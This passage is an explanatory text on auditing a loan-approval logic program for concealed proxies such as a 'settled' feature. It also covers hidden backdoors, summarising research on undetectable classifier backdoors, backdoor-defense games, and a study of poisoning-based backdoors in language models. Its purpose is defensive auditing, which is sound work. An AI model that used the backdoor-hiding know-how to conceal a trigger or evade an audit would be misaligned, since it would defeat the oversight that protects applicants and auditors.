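Adler and colleagues check this with the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups. Guessing from `settled` is wrong for 10% of G and 30% of H, so its balanced error rate is 20%. The aim is to raise this to 50%.

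With two groups, the common distribution lies halfway between them, which means 60 settled people in each. The auditor marks 30 settled people in G as not settled and 30 unsettled people in H as settled. If the auditor picks these people at random and changes no other feature, the expected results are:

| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Settled in G | 90 | 60 |
| Settled in H | 30 | 60 |
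| Group guessed correctly from `settled` | 80% | 50% |
| Approved in G | 53 | 47 |
| Approved in H | 27 | 33 |

The gap in approval rates falls from 26 points to 14, but accuracy drops by only two or three points. Accuracy is a poor measure here because some of the changed decisions were already wrong. Adler and colleagues also offer a consistency measure, which compares the new decisions with the program's earlier ones. In this example, 12 of the 200 decisions change, so consistency falls from 100% to 94%.

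A numerical feature such as income works similarly. Someone at the 80th percentile of their group is assigned an income halfway between the two groups' 80th percentiles. People keep their rank within their group, which preserves much of the useful information. The auditor can also make the change in steps of, say, 10% and plot how performance falls.

Adler and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which feature B was twice feature A, and C was A with the sign reversed. A decision tree classified the data perfectly using only A. An older method, which disturbs each feature separately, found no influence from B or C. With the new method, removing B or C reduced accuracy to 53%, close to the 50% that resulted from removing A. So the audit measures how much information about a feature reaches the decision, whether or not the model reads that feature. If it flagged ethnic group in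 the loan program, the auditor would still have to trace the rules to find that `settled` was responsible.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the method. It changes one feature at a time, so it can't guarantee that all the influence is gone. Two features may each be equally common in both groups but together still reveal the group. The method also ranked features in a seemingly arbitrary order on the German credit data, probably because the models were poor, although the consistency measure helped.

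Datta and colleagues later pointed out that the method assumes the chosen algorithms can learn how possible proxies relate to the other attributes. Their own method avoids this assumption but needs the program's code. Their postcode example suggests that the earlier method might also report an influence of race that doesn't exist. Removing race from the postcodes means assigning some applicants to different postcodes, which could change decisions even at the bank that lends in one white and one black postcode.

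### Proxies with a legitimate use

A lender might reply that `settled` does predict repayment. Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a use is acceptable, because a program can't determine that. They note that business necessity can excuse a proxy in American law, and that voluntary attributes such as hairstyle don't count as proxies there even when they correlate strongly with race. Income may reveal something about a person's health, but a lender has an obvious reason to ask about it.

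Whether a proxy is justified and whether the lender concealed it are separate questions. A lender that says it favours four districts, publishes the default rates behind this choice and reports the effect on each ethnic group isn't concealing anything, though it may still be discriminating. If it instead names the same list `settled` and tells auditors that the condition measures length of residence, it is concealing the proxy, even if the districts predict repayment well. The program alone can't show what the developer intended. Emails and earlier versions of the district list would be better evidence.

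If the lender claims that long residence matters, the auditor can test this by replacing `settled` with the number of years at the current address and learning the rules again. If accuracy stays about the same and the gap shrinks, the lender didn't need the districts. The auditor can also ask whether `settled` predicts repayment among people of the same ethnic group. The auditor can't tell from the sample of 200 whether it does for the 34 people whose decisions depend on `settled`, because all 18 in G are settled and only two of the 16 in H are. Any difference in repayment could be due to the district or to something else that differs between the groups. The lender would need to supply more data before claiming that the condition was necessary.

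### Conditions that never fire during the audit

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applicants, but random checks will miss strange behaviour on rare inputs.

An auditor can read every rule in a logic program, including rules that no applicant has yet triggered. For each unfolded rule, the auditor can invent an applicant who satisfies it and no other rule, then ask whether the lender should approve this person. The loan program requires five invented applicants. Rules containing `not` also need an applicant for each way the exception can apply. Being able to test each rule this way is probably the biggest advantage a readable program has against concealment, since a neural network has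 no list of conditions to work through.

The check fails if the rare condition is in the code that produces the base features, or if the auditor can only submit applications and see decisions. Even when the check finds a rule, it may not show whether the rule has a legitimate purpose. A rule about guarantors employed by the lender could exist to favour insiders, or because the lender can check their salaries.

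*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies how to detect a rare condition when an input activates it. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a function, such as a classifier, and an input, called the trigger, is then selected at random. The attacker changes the function's output on the trigger but on almost no other inputs. A defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

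For decision trees of limited size, the defender only has to count the questions that the tree asks about the input. If every combination of yes-or-no answers is equally likely, a random input reaches a particular leaf after k questions with probability 1/2^k. Suppose the original and altered trees each have at most 1,000 leaves and disagree on at most one input in a trillion. The trigger reaches a leaf after k1 questions in the original tree and after k2 questions in the altered one. Every input that reaches the same two leaves also gets different answers from the two trees, so:

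```
1 / 2^(k1+k2)  ≤  share of inputs where the trees disagree  ≤  1 / 10^12
k1 + k2  ≥  40
```

At least one of the two leaves must therefore be 20 or more questions deep. A random trigger has at most a 1,000/2^20 chance, or about 0.1%, of reaching a leaf that deep in the original tree. The deep leaf is almost certainly in the altered tree, so the defender can reject any input that needs 20 or more questions.

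This result depends on the trigger being random and on every input being equally likely. Among real applicants, some inputs are more common than others, and a developer who wants to favour a particular person chooses the trigger deliberately.

### Does the defence extend to logic programs?

Christiano and colleagues don't discuss logic programs, and their proof for trees doesn't carry over directly. Every input to a tree reaches exactly one leaf, but a logic program's decision can depend on several rules, so there is no single depth to measure.

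Another of their results seems to cover short rules. They prove that if a computer can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, it can also efficiently defend that class. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's outputs, then combines the learned functions' outputs on the input by vote. Because the altered outputs are so rare, most samples won't contain any. By a standard result in learning theory, propositional rule sets are efficiently learnable in this sense if the number of conditions per rule has a fixed limit. Such rule sets should therefore be defendable, though again only against a random trigger.

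Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. A logic program can represent such a circuit with one auxiliary predicate for each gate. The result should therefore also apply to larger logic programs that contain `not` and many layers of definitions. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a defence exists for Boolean formulas, which are circuits that use each gate's result only once. This open question includes unfolded rule sets with no limit on rule length.

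A formula found by Thomas Read shows why unfolding is still worthwhile. It differs from a much simpler formula on a single input, yet nothing unusual happens at any of its gates on that input. Multiplying out the brackets reveals the rare case as one very long list of conditions, and unfolding does the same for a logic program.

### Programs too intricate to analyse

An auditor who has every line of a program may still be unable to compute which features it depends on, because that problem is NP-complete once rules contain `not`. The auditor can still see the program's size and use its dependency graph to rule out any feature that `approve` has no path to. Checking the other features requires a solver.

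If the solver runs out of time, the check is inconclusive, and the auditor should report that rather than a pass. A program with thousands of rules for deciding on ordinary loans is suspicious in itself, and the auditor can ask the lender to justify the length or replace the program.

With neural networks, the auditor may not get even this warning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some classifiers can carry a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. In one version, which works for any model, an auditor who can only query the model can't find an input on which it differs from the clean one. In the stronger version, the auditor sees all the weights and the training data and still can't detect the backdoor. They prove the stronger version only for certain simple networks trained with random features, not for all networks. But a network of normal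 size with normal-looking weights can contain such a backdoor, whereas a small unfolded rule set has no comparable place to hide one.

A surrogate won't necessarily help. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) prove in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* that a surrogate decision tree can understate even extreme discrimination by the model it describes.

An auditor has a better chance of finding a backdoor if the attacker planted it only by mislabelling training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a training procedure that can install a hidden condition from labelled examples can also learn that condition. An auditor with as many labelled examples, drawn in the same way, can therefore recover the condition by running the same procedure. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the recovery both worked when the condition was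 learnable, and both stayed at chance when it wasn't.

The argument should also apply to ILP if the developer tampers only with the labels, but the auditor needs examples in which the hidden condition holds, and these may be hard to get. The argument doesn't cover conditions that the developer writes directly, such as the definition of `settled`.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

The auditor could approve the vocabulary before learning begins. The lender would submit every predicate and definition in the language bias, and the auditor would probably reject `settled` or insist on a name like `lives_in_favoured_district`. This deals with misleading names and obvious proxies, but the review takes time from someone who knows both lending and the city, and it must be repeated whenever a definition changes. Banning every feature that correlates with ethnicity would leave little to learn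 from, because in this sample even the income rule approves more people in G than in H.

Size limits make the program easier to analyse and support the theoretical defence for short rules. The limits should apply after unfolding, because a developer could otherwise move the complexity into the definitions. The loan program would easily meet a limit of ten unfolded rules with four conditions each. A lender whose data needs more rules would lose accuracy. On the census data, for example, even 69 long rules did worse than a black box.

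Requiring each rule to cover a minimum share of applicants makes rare conditions harder to include. The auditor should count only applicants whom no other rule approves, because a rule can cover many people and still change very few decisions. The sample also has to be large, because a rule that covers too few people can pass by chance in a small one. Suppose the minimum is 1% and a rule really covers 0.2% of applicants. In a sample of 200, it would reach the required two applicants about 6% of the time. In a sample of 10,000, it would have practically no chance of reaching the required 100.

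This measure disadvantages people in unusual situations. A rule that accepts foreign credit records for recent refugees might cover one applicant in a thousand and still be fair. The auditor could allow such rules if the lender explains each one in writing and a person reviews every decision that relies on it. A minimum for whole rules also misses a narrow exception inside a common rule, so the auditor needs to count how many applicants each `not` condition affects.

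Independent relearning goes further than re-running the lender's materials. The auditor collects separate examples, chooses the vocabulary and learns a new program. This is useful because a developer can choose the most presentable program from many equally accurate ones. The auditor should compare the two programs' decisions rather than their text, and look closely at the applicants on whom they disagree. If several relearned programs are as accurate as the lender's but have a much smaller gap between G and H, the lender has to explain why it didn't use one of them.

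This countermeasure demands the most from the auditor, who needs repayment data, ILP expertise and enough computing time for several searches. It can also fail if the new data has the same bias as the old. An easier step is for the auditor to choose the random seed and the order of the examples before the lender's official run, which removes two ways of steering the result. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs that a company ran an agreed training procedure correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and it wouldn't help if the dishonest developer had chosen the procedure, vocabulary or examples.
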